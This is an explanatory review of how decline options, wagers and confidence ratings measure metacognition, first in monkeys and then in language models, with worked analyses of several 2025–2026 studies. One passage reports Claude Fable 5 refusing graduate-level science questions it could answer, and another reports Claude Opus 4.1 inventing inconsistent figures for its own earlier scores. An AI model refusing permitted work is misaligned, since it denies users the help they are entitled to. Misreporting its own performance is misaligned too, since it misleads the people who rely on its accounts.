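Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen used this principle in a 2009 experiment with macaques. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes the task, in which a monkey watched a cloud of moving dots and looked at one of two targets to show which way the dots were moving. A right answer earned a reward. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone. The monkey could look at this "sure bet" instead to get a smaller but certain reward.

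Kiani and Shadlen varied how strongly the dots moved in one direction and how long they stayed on the screen. On trials with the same motion strength and duration, the monkeys were more accurate when they turned down the sure bet than when it wasn't available.

A monkey that had learned to take the sure bet whenever the motion was weak or brief wouldn't show this difference. The monkeys also couldn't have watched more carefully on trials with a sure bet, because they didn't yet know which trials those were. The absence of a sure bet was unlikely to surprise them, since half of all trials had none. The most natural explanation is that the monkeys used something that varied between trials of the same nominal difficulty and was related to whether they were right.

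Some of that variation may have come from the moving dots themselves. As Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) explain in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, a computer generates the dots partly at random, so two clips with the same nominal strength can contain different amounts of useful motion. An experimenter can remove this difference by replaying the same clip.

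Zylberberg and colleagues also made the strength of the motion fluctuate more from frame to frame without changing its average. When the motion was weak, the added fluctuation made monkeys and people answer faster and with more confidence, although their accuracy hardly changed. Learned avoidance doesn't predict this, because the fluctuating clips brought no more reward than the steady ones. The result does fit the idea that people and monkeys keep a running tally of noisy evidence and are surer when the tally quickly favours one side.

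The matched comparison doesn't rule out the 2008 model, which also predicts a gap among boxes of equal density. Recordings from the monkeys' brains don't clearly separate confidence from the decision either. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes neurons that were most active when the monkey chose one direction, least active when it chose the other, and in between when it took the sure bet. A single signal could therefore carry both the choice and the confidence in it. Crystal and Foote could call this signal a primary representation, and others could call it the monkey's confidence.

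### Private signals and public cues

Hampton suggests asking whether an outside observer could use the same information as the agent. Others can observe a public cue, such as the pitch of a tone, the length of a delay or how long the agent takes to answer. A private signal, such as the strength of a memory, is available only to the agent. With a language model, the topic or wording of a question can be a public cue.

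An agent can learn to respond to a private signal just as it learns to respond to a light. An animal that learned when to decline may therefore still be monitoring itself. The experimenter has to find out which signal it learned to respond to, and Hampton thinks the only way to establish that the signal was private is to rule out the public ones.

He identifies three kinds of public explanation. The first is that the agent has learned which stimuli or conditions lead to errors. The second is that it uses its own behaviour as a cue. Animals often hesitate or look back and forth when they have no ready answer, and they could learn to decline whenever they have been slow. The third is response competition, which can occur when the decline option and the possible answers appear together. An animal with a ready answer gives it immediately, while one without an answer has more time to choose the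 decline option.

Response time is a particular problem for bets placed after an answer. Kornell, Son and Terrace's monkeys took longer over wrong answers and bet less after long response times, a habit they could have carried over to the memory task. An experimenter could compare answers that took equally long and check whether the monkeys still bet more on right answers than on wrong ones.

Response time might also explain an odd result from a 1998 memory experiment by Smith's group. Two monkeys saw four shapes in a row and then judged whether a test shape had been among them. They remembered the first and last shapes best, and declined more often when the test shape came from the middle of the list than when it came from either end. The experimenters drew at random from 101 shapes, so no shape signalled a difficult test. But both monkeys declined most often when the test shape had not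 been in the list, even though one of them, Baker, was usually right on those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer them, which would mean he was reacting to his own delay even when it was a poor guide to his accuracy.

Hampton's own 2001 experiment avoids most of these problems. The monkeys saw new images every day and decided whether to take the test before the test appeared, so they had no answers to hesitate over. He considers one remaining possibility, that the monkeys could tell from their posture or general alertness whether they had been paying attention. This would explain why they declined when there had been no image only if seeing an image also triggered the attentive state. Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were probably using a private signal.

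The dispute has continued. Looking back after ten years, Beran (2019) wrote that there were still important empirical and theoretical challenges to accepting that some animals are metacognitive.

### Which designs leave which explanations open

The checklist below has a column for each of Hampton's three public explanations. It omits the constant pull in the 2008 model because none of these decline designs rules that out by itself.

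| Design | Learned avoidance | Response competition | Own hesitation as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline option beside the answers, familiar stimuli | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Decision to decline before the test appears | Possible unless stimuli and delays are new | Ruled out | Unlikely |
| Bet or rating after the answer | Possible unless stimuli are new | Ruled out | Possible |
| Delayed, reordered feedback | Unlikely with new stimuli | Possible if options appear together | Possible |
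| Transfer to a very different task | Unlikely | Possible if options appear together | Possible |
| Several tasks mixed at random | Possible if the agent has practised declining in each | Possible if options appear together | Possible |
| Decline option compared with "middle" | Less likely if the two responses differ | Possible | Possible |
| Sure bet after matched stimuli | Ruled out if the stimuli are identical | Possible | Possible |

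## Giving forced and decline trials to a language model

A language model normally starts each conversation without any information from earlier ones. An experimenter can therefore ask it the same question in two separate conversations, once with an option to decline and once without, and the first attempt won't affect the second, as it might with a monkey or a student who remembers the question.

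With these paired runs, every question the model declined also has a forced answer. The experimenter can count how many of the declined questions the model got right in the forced run, instead of estimating its accuracy on them with the mixture formula.

Giving each question twice, once as a forced trial and once with the option to decline, doubles the number of queries, but each query is far more informative. Paired runs on 300 questions (600 queries) would measure the imaginary agent's monitoring as precisely as its confidence ratings did. Separate forced and choice trials would need about 2,500 queries to match that precision.

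The main complication is that a model may answer the same question differently in the forced and decline trials. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes a game in which models could hand questions to a teammate. When they chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given in an earlier forced test. Some variation is random, because models usually choose each word by chance from several likely ones. Experimenters can turn off most of this randomness, but a change in the prompt (the text the model receives) can still change the answer.

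To measure this instability, an experimenter can run the forced test twice with slightly different wording and no decline option. If the model changes 20% of its answers between these runs, a similar rate of change when the decline option is added is no cause for concern. More forced runs also show how often the model gets each question right, which is more informative than a single result.

### Four models with a fifth option

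*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment that used paired runs. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next-80B, all much older than the leading models of December 2026. The questions were obscure factual ones from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each had one right option and three wrong ones written by another model.

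In the first phase, the models had to answer 1,000 questions. The researchers measured confidence from the probability a model gave to its chosen option. They had already rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on another 1,000 questions. In the second phase, the models saw the original 1,000 questions again, with a fifth option to decline.

GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it was right on 30.0% of the questions, wrong on 13.4% and declined 56.6%. It was therefore right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, a chosen-forced difference of 5.4 points. The mixture formula gives its accuracy on the declined questions:

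*D* = (0.637 − 0.434 × 0.691) / 0.566 ≈ 0.60

If the new prompt didn't change how accurately GPT-4o answered the remaining questions, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. Declining would then have avoided 229 errors but given up 337 right answers, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-4o's forced answers to the declined questions would show its accuracy on them directly.

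The table applies the same calculation to all four models.

| Model | Forced accuracy | Declined | Right when answering by choice (*C*) | Estimated accuracy on declined questions (*D*) | Gap (*C* − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% | 10 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% | 8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% | 11 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% | 13 points |

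(For accuracy by choice, Kumaran and colleagues give 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, but their counts of right and wrong answers imply the lower figures in the table.)

DeepSeek declined three times as often as Gemma, but its gap was only slightly larger. All the gaps are small compared with the quiz player's 54 points, and each has a standard error of 3 or 4 points. The models' decline rates therefore reflect their thresholds much more than their monitoring sensitivity. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions, much like the five rats that took nearly every test.

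### What the decisions depended on

Kumaran and colleagues modelled GPT-4o's chance of declining as a smooth function of its confidence in the forced run. They estimated the indifference point, where GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline, at about 77% confidence. This estimate is uncertain, because the coefficients they report for a statistical model with confidence as the only predictor give 56%.

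They also tested several public cues. One was the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options shuffled. The others were how closely Wikipedia search results matched the question, and ten numbers summarising its topic and wording. When they included all the predictors in one statistical model, confidence had about ten times as strong an effect on declining as any other predictor. This counts against the idea that GPT-4o had simply learned to avoid certain topics, although the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' text.

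The third phase tested whether changing a model's internal state would change how often it declined. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers while Gemma answered questions with the decline option available, and calculated the average difference between 25 high-confidence trials and 25 low-confidence ones. They then used a technique called activation steering, adding this difference to Gemma's numbers or subtracting it from them while the model worked on 500 other questions.

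Gemma normally declined about 28% of these questions. The strongest push towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and the strongest push towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%. The researchers concluded that confidence drives whether Gemma declines. They attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from the decline option to the answers, and about a quarter to a change in how Gemma used its confidence.

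However, they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The difference they added and subtracted may therefore represent a readiness to decline as much as doubt about the answer. Shifting probability away from declining is also very close to the result they wanted to explain. Deriving the difference from forced trials, where the model can't decline, would be a better test.

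In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to decline if that likelihood was below a stated threshold. The researchers tested thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, which took 11,000 queries for most models.

All four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but they did not follow it closely. A model that is 80% confident should start declining when the threshold passes 80%. At that confidence, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of about 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. The models may have been too cautious, or the confidence they acted on may have differed from the confidence the researchers measured.

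GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about one percentage point for each ten-point increase in the confidence threshold. Telling it to answer only when it is more than 90% confident would therefore not make 90% of its answers correct.

### The wording of the decline option

The prompt for the second phase included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and advice to the model to play it safe, although every question did have a correct answer. The forced prompt had no such warning, so the decline option was not the only difference between the two runs.

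A model that believed the warning should have become less sure of every answer. Suppose it was 80% sure of an option when one of the four had to be right. If it now thought that one question in five had no right option, its confidence should fall to 64%. The model may therefore have declined some questions because it thought no option was right, rather than because it didn't know which one was. The fourth-phase prompt did not include the warning, so its results are easier to interpret. Ideally, the two prompts in a paired test would differ only in the decline option.

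Gemma's results also depended on the wording of the prompt. It declined 27.2% of questions in the second phase, but with the original fourth-phase prompt it declined fewer than 5% until the stated threshold reached 80%, and only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%.

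Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced decline rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen one was not unusual. But selecting a prompt by its decline rate partly guarantees that the model will seem to follow the threshold. An experimenter who had tried only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a threshold at all. It is therefore worth testing several wordings on separate questions before the main experiment and reporting the results for all of them.

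### Handing the question to a teammate

Ackerman gave models a reason to decline without asking them about uncertainty. In his Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt showed 50 earlier questions and which ones the teammate had got right.

The best threshold under the payoff formula is the teammate's accuracy. A model whose teammate gets 40% right should delegate whenever its own chance of answering correctly is below 40%. Experimenters can therefore raise or lower the threshold by changing the teammate's record. Nearly all the models delegated more often to a better teammate.

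Before the game, each model took a forced test on the same questions. Ackerman then checked whether models were more likely to answer questions in the game if they had got them right on the test. He tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 without extended reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1. The models answered graduate-level science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

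A model could also do well by delegating questions that look difficult to anyone. To account for this, Ackerman measured public cues such as the question's topic and length, human ratings of its difficulty, and the share of characters that weren't letters. Where he could get the probabilities behind a model's answers, he also used the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for other measurements.

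Many models showed a statistically significant link between getting a question right in the forced test and choosing to answer it in the game, but the largest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3. Newer models generally did better. The quiz player's choice to answer has an ordinary correlation of 0.55 with being right, and the same correlation for GPT-4o, calculated from the figures in the earlier experiment, is about 0.10. Lucky guesses would keep the correlation well below 1 even for an agent with excellent insight.

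The correlations were low partly because models were reluctant to delegate. Some rarely did so even when the teammate had got every question right. OpenAI's models were almost always too ready to answer, which Ackerman thinks may come from their training. Such a model may know when it is uncertain even if the game can't reveal it.

Models also misused public cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions without being asked, but its explanations were inconsistent. For one question it said its earlier score was 22%, and for another it said 64%, although the prompt had not indicated which of its answers were right.

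The game also tests whether a model's insight is useful in practice, because a team that delegates the right questions should score higher than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, beating the better member's solo score by 5.4 points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on short-answer factual ones.

Ackerman also tried a version in which the model first chose whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again only if it chose to answer. This reduces response competition. The models he retested generally still showed the effect, but more weakly. In another version, models earned one point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and scored zero for passing. Their choices then depended more on how hard the question would seem to other people, which suggests that having a teammate had reduced the influence of public cues.

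### Stating the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess on a hard exam. They argue that training and testing both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as the quiz did when a blank scored no higher than an error. They want developers to change the scoring of the main existing benchmarks, because adding a few tests for made-up answers wouldn't outweigh all those that reward guessing.

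If a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, the payoff formula gives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer at a threshold of *t*. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%. A prompt can include the threshold, the penalty or both. If it includes neither, the threshold is left to the model.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, show how much this can vary. They asked three models questions from PopQA, which includes many about little-known facts, and told them to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. (The paper's appendix lists the model it calls GPT-5 mini under the identifier for GPT-5.5, so it isn't certain which one the researchers ran.)

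One method uses a prompt that asks the model to rate its confidence, lists a few principles such as telling the truth, and states the scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under this rule, the model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above (0.4 + 1)/2, or 70%.

When the model said "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess, which served as a forced answer. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It declined 64% of those it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. These rates give a two-level AUROC of 0.72. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.55 in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, which used different questions and a different format.

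The best guess came in the same response as "I don't know", so the model might have put less effort into it than into a forced answer in a fresh conversation. Its decisions to decline would then look better targeted than they were. The results suggest this wasn't a serious problem. GPT-5 mini got about 55% of all questions wrong when its best guesses were counted, almost the same as when Zong and colleagues simply asked it the questions.

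GPT-5 mini's declines were fairly well targeted, but its threshold for declining was poor. Only about 65% of the answers it gave were right, which is too low when declining earns 0.4 points. It earned an average of 0.34 points per question, but would have earned 0.40 by declining everything. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which earned 0.37, and Llama 3 8B, which earned 0.21, would also have scored higher by declining everything.

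Changing the payoffs showed that GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating the best threshold. In a version of the prompt without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which should raise the threshold from 70% to over 99%. About 42% of the model's answers were wrong with either penalty. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5%. Declining then earned more than a correct answer, but the reported rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions.

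Experimenters should therefore estimate a model's threshold from its choices, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with students, rather than assume it is the one the payoffs imply.

Asking for a confidence rating also made GPT-5 mini decline much less often. It answered 56% of the questions when asked for a rating and only 25% when not. This is another reason to collect confidence ratings in a separate run.

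### How benchmarks score blanks

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. This is equivalent to one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining, so a model scores best by answering only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

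When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the top score was 4.8, from Claude Opus 4.1. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs it, now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and correct answers to 79% of questions. If every response counts as right, wrong or declined, those figures imply that the model got about 12% wrong and declined about 9%.

On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43, with 67% of questions answered correctly. That implies it got 24% wrong and declined 9%. If the questions were comparable, the newer model scored 24 points higher because it got more questions right, and it declined no more often.

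The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in November 2026 among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of about 57%, or 12 wrong answers for every 21 questions it didn't get right.

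The penalty for a wrong answer determines which model does better. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon got exactly 45% right, the lowest figure that fits Voss's description. It would then have got about 2% wrong and scored 43, compared with Claude's 67. With a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer, Gemini would score 24 and Claude −29. Gemini would outscore Claude once the penalty exceeded about 3.5 points, although either model might decline more often if it were told about the harsher penalty.

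A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, at 1%. None of these scores uses forced answers to the declined questions, so they don't show whether a model declined the right ones. Adding a forced run would show this and would at most double the cost.

### Other reasons for not answering

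A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly because its developer's safety policy forbids answering it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how much such refusals can distort a score. The testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The score was 93.2% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but 55.6% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures.

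On more than a third of all the questions, therefore, Fable 5 refused and the older model then answered correctly. Treating those refusals as signs of uncertainty would make Fable 5 seem very bad at recognising what it knows. The substitution also mixes answers from two models, so the results no longer show how well either one monitors itself. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 67 on AA-Omniscience also came from a run with a substitute model available.

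Running each question with and without a decline option can help separate refusals from declines. A model that declines because it is unsure will usually guess when it has no decline option, while a policy refusal should appear in both runs. This test is imperfect because models sometimes answer "I don't know" even on forced trials. Ackerman excluded questions that drew such answers from his short-answer tests. If these are mostly questions the model can't answer correctly, excluding them inflates its forced accuracy and omits some of its best decisions to decline.

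Some questions have no right answer, or leave out information needed to find it. No forced answer to these questions can be right, and declining is correct however much the model knows. Zong and colleagues do not count declining such questions as declining from ignorance. The reasons for declining can be hard to tell apart. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, give the example of a medical system that should say "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, when patient information is missing, or when the question is outside its scope.

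To study uncertainty, experimenters can ask harmless questions with known answers and offer separate responses for "I don't know", "this question has no right answer" and "I can't help with this". In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the "no right answer" response would have shown how many of GPT-4o's 566 declines came from the false warning.

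## Confidence ratings from language models and whether they match declining

An experimenter can make a language model answer every question and measure its confidence in each answer, instead of offering it a decline option. One run then gives a whole accuracy-coverage curve. But the curve shows how the model would use a decline option only if the model would decline the questions on which its measured confidence is lowest. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that this is often a poor assumption, though they all tested models older than the leading models of December 2026.

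### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence rating, which can be a number, a phrase such as "fairly confident", or a yes or no. This works with any model and requires at most one more short query per question.

The second method measures confidence from the probabilities the model gives to its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. For open answers, Cacioli averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities over the whole answer, so that long answers didn't score lower just for being long. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy for two small models, from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1%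 for Gemma-2.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to collect, but many developers don't provide them. They also partly reflect how predictable the wording is, so a right answer in unusual words may get a low probability. They are less useful for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. By the time such a model picks a letter, its working has usually reached an answer, so the letter's probability is close to 1 whether or not the working was sound.

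The third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers to "Who was the first emperor of Rome?" are "Augustus", the confidence is 80%. This needs no special access to the model, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. The method also misses errors that the model makes every time. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten answers, its confidence is 100% even though the answer is wrong.

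| Measure | Access needed | Extra cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Any model | One short query at most | Depends on the wording and the scale |
| Token probability | The developer must provide probabilities | Almost none | Less informative for reasoning models |
| Agreement among ten answers | Any model that varies its answers | Nine more answers | Misses errors that the model repeats |

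*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement on 842 questions, of which small models got 28% right. On resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects monitoring sensitivity, agreement scored 0.064 and stated confidence 0.032. A perfect measure would have scored 0.20 (0.28 × 0.72). Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, but only because its rescaled values stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much as the flat quiz player's ratings did.

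With full access to a model, an experimenter can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read confidence from the model's internal numbers. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its ten answers to a question would disagree. They recorded the earliest layer at which each probe worked. In half of the 24 combinations of model and question set, the probe at that layer did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. These probes may detect a public cue, such as the topic, rather than the state of the model's knowledge.

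### How models use a 0–100 scale

Language models use few of the 101 levels on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence with a whole number. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 different numbers.

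Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 to 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. Even a cutoff of 100, the strictest possible, would therefore accept all of these answers, about one in five of which were wrong. Reading 100 as 79% would correct the overconfidence, but no adjustment to the ratings can show which of the tied answers are more likely to be right.

Dai and Wang then varied the confidence scale. Across the six models and a seventh, the M-ratio averaged 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.82 on a 0–20 scale and 0.76 on the usual 0–100 scale. Every model scored higher with 0–20 than with 0–100, so they recommend trying the 0–20 scale.

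Unusual ranges worked badly. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models still mostly gave ratings near the top, and their scores fell. On a scale from 3 to 38, one small model, Qwen3-30B, gave a number well outside the range 21% of the time. The models seem to favour familiar numbers whatever the scale means.

### A different formula for meta-d′

The case for the 0–20 scale depends largely on the M-ratio, but Dai and Wang's formula for meta-d′ isn't the standard one. They chose a cutoff, counted ratings above it as "high", and calculated

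*z*(share of right answers rated high) − *z*(share of wrong answers rated high)

This is an older score called type 2 d′. To find meta-d′ proper, an experimenter has to fit the ideal-observer model described earlier.

Fleming and Lau explain that type 2 d′ assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. This can't be true if the signals behind the answers also follow such curves. Type 2 d′ therefore changes with how freely someone gives high ratings. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 has an M-ratio of 1 by definition. Its type 2 d′ is 1.1 if it rates 76% of its answers "high" and 1.5 if it rates only 16% "high". Dividing these scores by d′ would give 0.56 and 0.75, even though the observer's monitoring is perfect in both cases.

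Changing the scale also changes which ratings count as high. Under one of Dai and Wang's two cutoffs, any rating of 91 or above counted as high on the 0–100 scale, but only a 5 did on the 0–5 scale. This alone could explain some of the difference between scales.

The ratio's denominator, d′, is also a problem. Dai and Wang calculated it from the same table of confidence and correctness as meta-d′, using a different cutoff. Cacioli's objection to the M-ratio for open questions applies here, because the ratio would always be exactly 1 if both measures used the same cutoff. Dividing each model's reported meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives the d′ they must have used. This d′ is between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, so it doesn't seem to measure skill at the main task.

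For LLaMA-4-Scout, changing the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20 also raised the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) from 0.76 to 0.83. Meta-d′ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55, while the implied d′ fell from 2.00 to 1.87. Most of the increase in the ratio therefore came from the lower d′, even though the model's accuracy was slightly higher on the shorter scale.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78% of questions right overall, and 79% of those it rated 100. It must therefore have rated about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones at 100. Even if its other ratings had separated right from wrong perfectly, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6, but the reported value is 0.79.

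The improvement in calibration largely disappears when the answers are grouped differently. With groups covering equal ranges of confidence, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error on the general-knowledge questions fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With the same number of answers in each group, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but these results don't establish that it is better. Comparing the AUROC on each scale would be a fairer test, because AUROC needs neither a cutoff nor a d′. The crowding of ratings is a simpler finding that doesn't depend on either formula, and an experimenter can check for it by counting how often each rating appears before calculating any score.

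Servajean and Servajean are the better source for M-ratios that can be compared with people's, because they used two-choice tasks and fitted meta-d′ in the standard way. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all had M-ratios between 0.5 and 1 on all three tasks. On one task, Mistral used essentially only two points of a five-point scale, so ratings can crowd onto a few values even on short scales.

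Type 2 d′ can still be useful if it is labelled as such, especially when a model only answers yes or no. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash was right about whether it knew the answer on 90.7% of questions. It answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so saying yes every time would have been right more often. Its type 2 d′ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

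Even the best of these scores would be a poor basis for deciding when to decline. Claude said it didn't know the answer to 18% of the questions, but it got 82% of those right when asked. Declining all of them would have lost more than four right answers for every error avoided.

### Numbers, labels and passes

Ghosh and colleagues tested directly whether different ways of asking give the same result. They gave five Qwen2.5 models 3,000 questions each, half of them factual and half mathematical, and measured confidence in three formats:

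- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0

The threshold for treating the formats as equivalent, set before the experiment, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for every pair. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing, and −0.069 between numbers and passing. The negative correlation means the models were, if anything, slightly more likely to pass on questions they had given higher confidence numbers.

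Of the 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions with those ratings. Under the payoffs, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that really had a 90% chance of being right should therefore never pass, because answering would earn it an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points.

The passes may have been more sensible than the ratings. The models were right on only 28% of the 842 questions described earlier. At that accuracy, an answer loses 1.16 points on average, so passing is the better policy on most questions. The disagreement between passes and ratings doesn't show which is the better measure of the model's knowledge.

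The disagreement arises partly because 87% of ratings lie between 90 and 100. Small and possibly meaningless differences therefore decide most of the ranking, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Crowding alone wouldn't make the correlation negative, but pooling all five models could, and the total of 15,000 suggests that the figures do pool them. If one model gives high ratings and passes often, while another gives lower ratings and rarely passes, the pooled correlation would be negative even if each model's ratings and passes agreed.

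These were also small models from a single family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). One of them hadn't been trained to follow instructions and used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea". Larger models may well be more consistent, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much two formats disagree in the best current models. It is still a reason to check whether they agree in the model being tested.

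### Predicting declines better than errors

In larger models, stated confidence predicts declining better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This is the main finding of Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, which builds on the four-phase experiment described earlier.

Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence, before being told that it could decline. Later it received its answer again and chose whether to show that answer to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Because the model had already answered, Kumaran could also grade the answers it withheld and fill in all four cells of the table of confidence and correctness.

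He calculated two AUROCs for each measure of confidence, one for telling right answers from wrong ones and one for telling answers the model kept from answers it withdrew. The decision-truth gap is the second minus the first. The table gives results for four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B), each on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

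| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median decision-truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.02 |

(The median for the 0–100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on one set of questions, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100.)

Stated confidence predicted errors weakly, but was clearly better at predicting whether the model would decline. Token probability predicted errors better than stated confidence did, and predicted declining about equally well. Stated confidence also predicted declining better than it predicted errors in reasoning models, which rated their confidence using labels. This gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Removing a cautionary sentence from the prompt made the models decline less often but didn't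 remove the gap.

Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to keep its answer more than its estimate of whether that answer is right.

### A threshold on a noisy estimate

A decision-truth gap can also arise when confidence only estimates correctness and includes no separate readiness to commit. For example, the imaginary agent that faces 300 questions is perfectly calibrated at 95%, 75% and 50%, and declines whenever its confidence is 50%. Its confidence predicts its declines perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.76, because some of its guesses are lucky. Its decision-truth gap is therefore 0.24, larger than most of the gaps that Kumaran found.

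Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can explain. He fits a straight line that predicts each stated rating from the answer's token probability, then subtracts the prediction from the rating. The remainder, called the residual, is positive if the model gave a higher rating than the line predicted.

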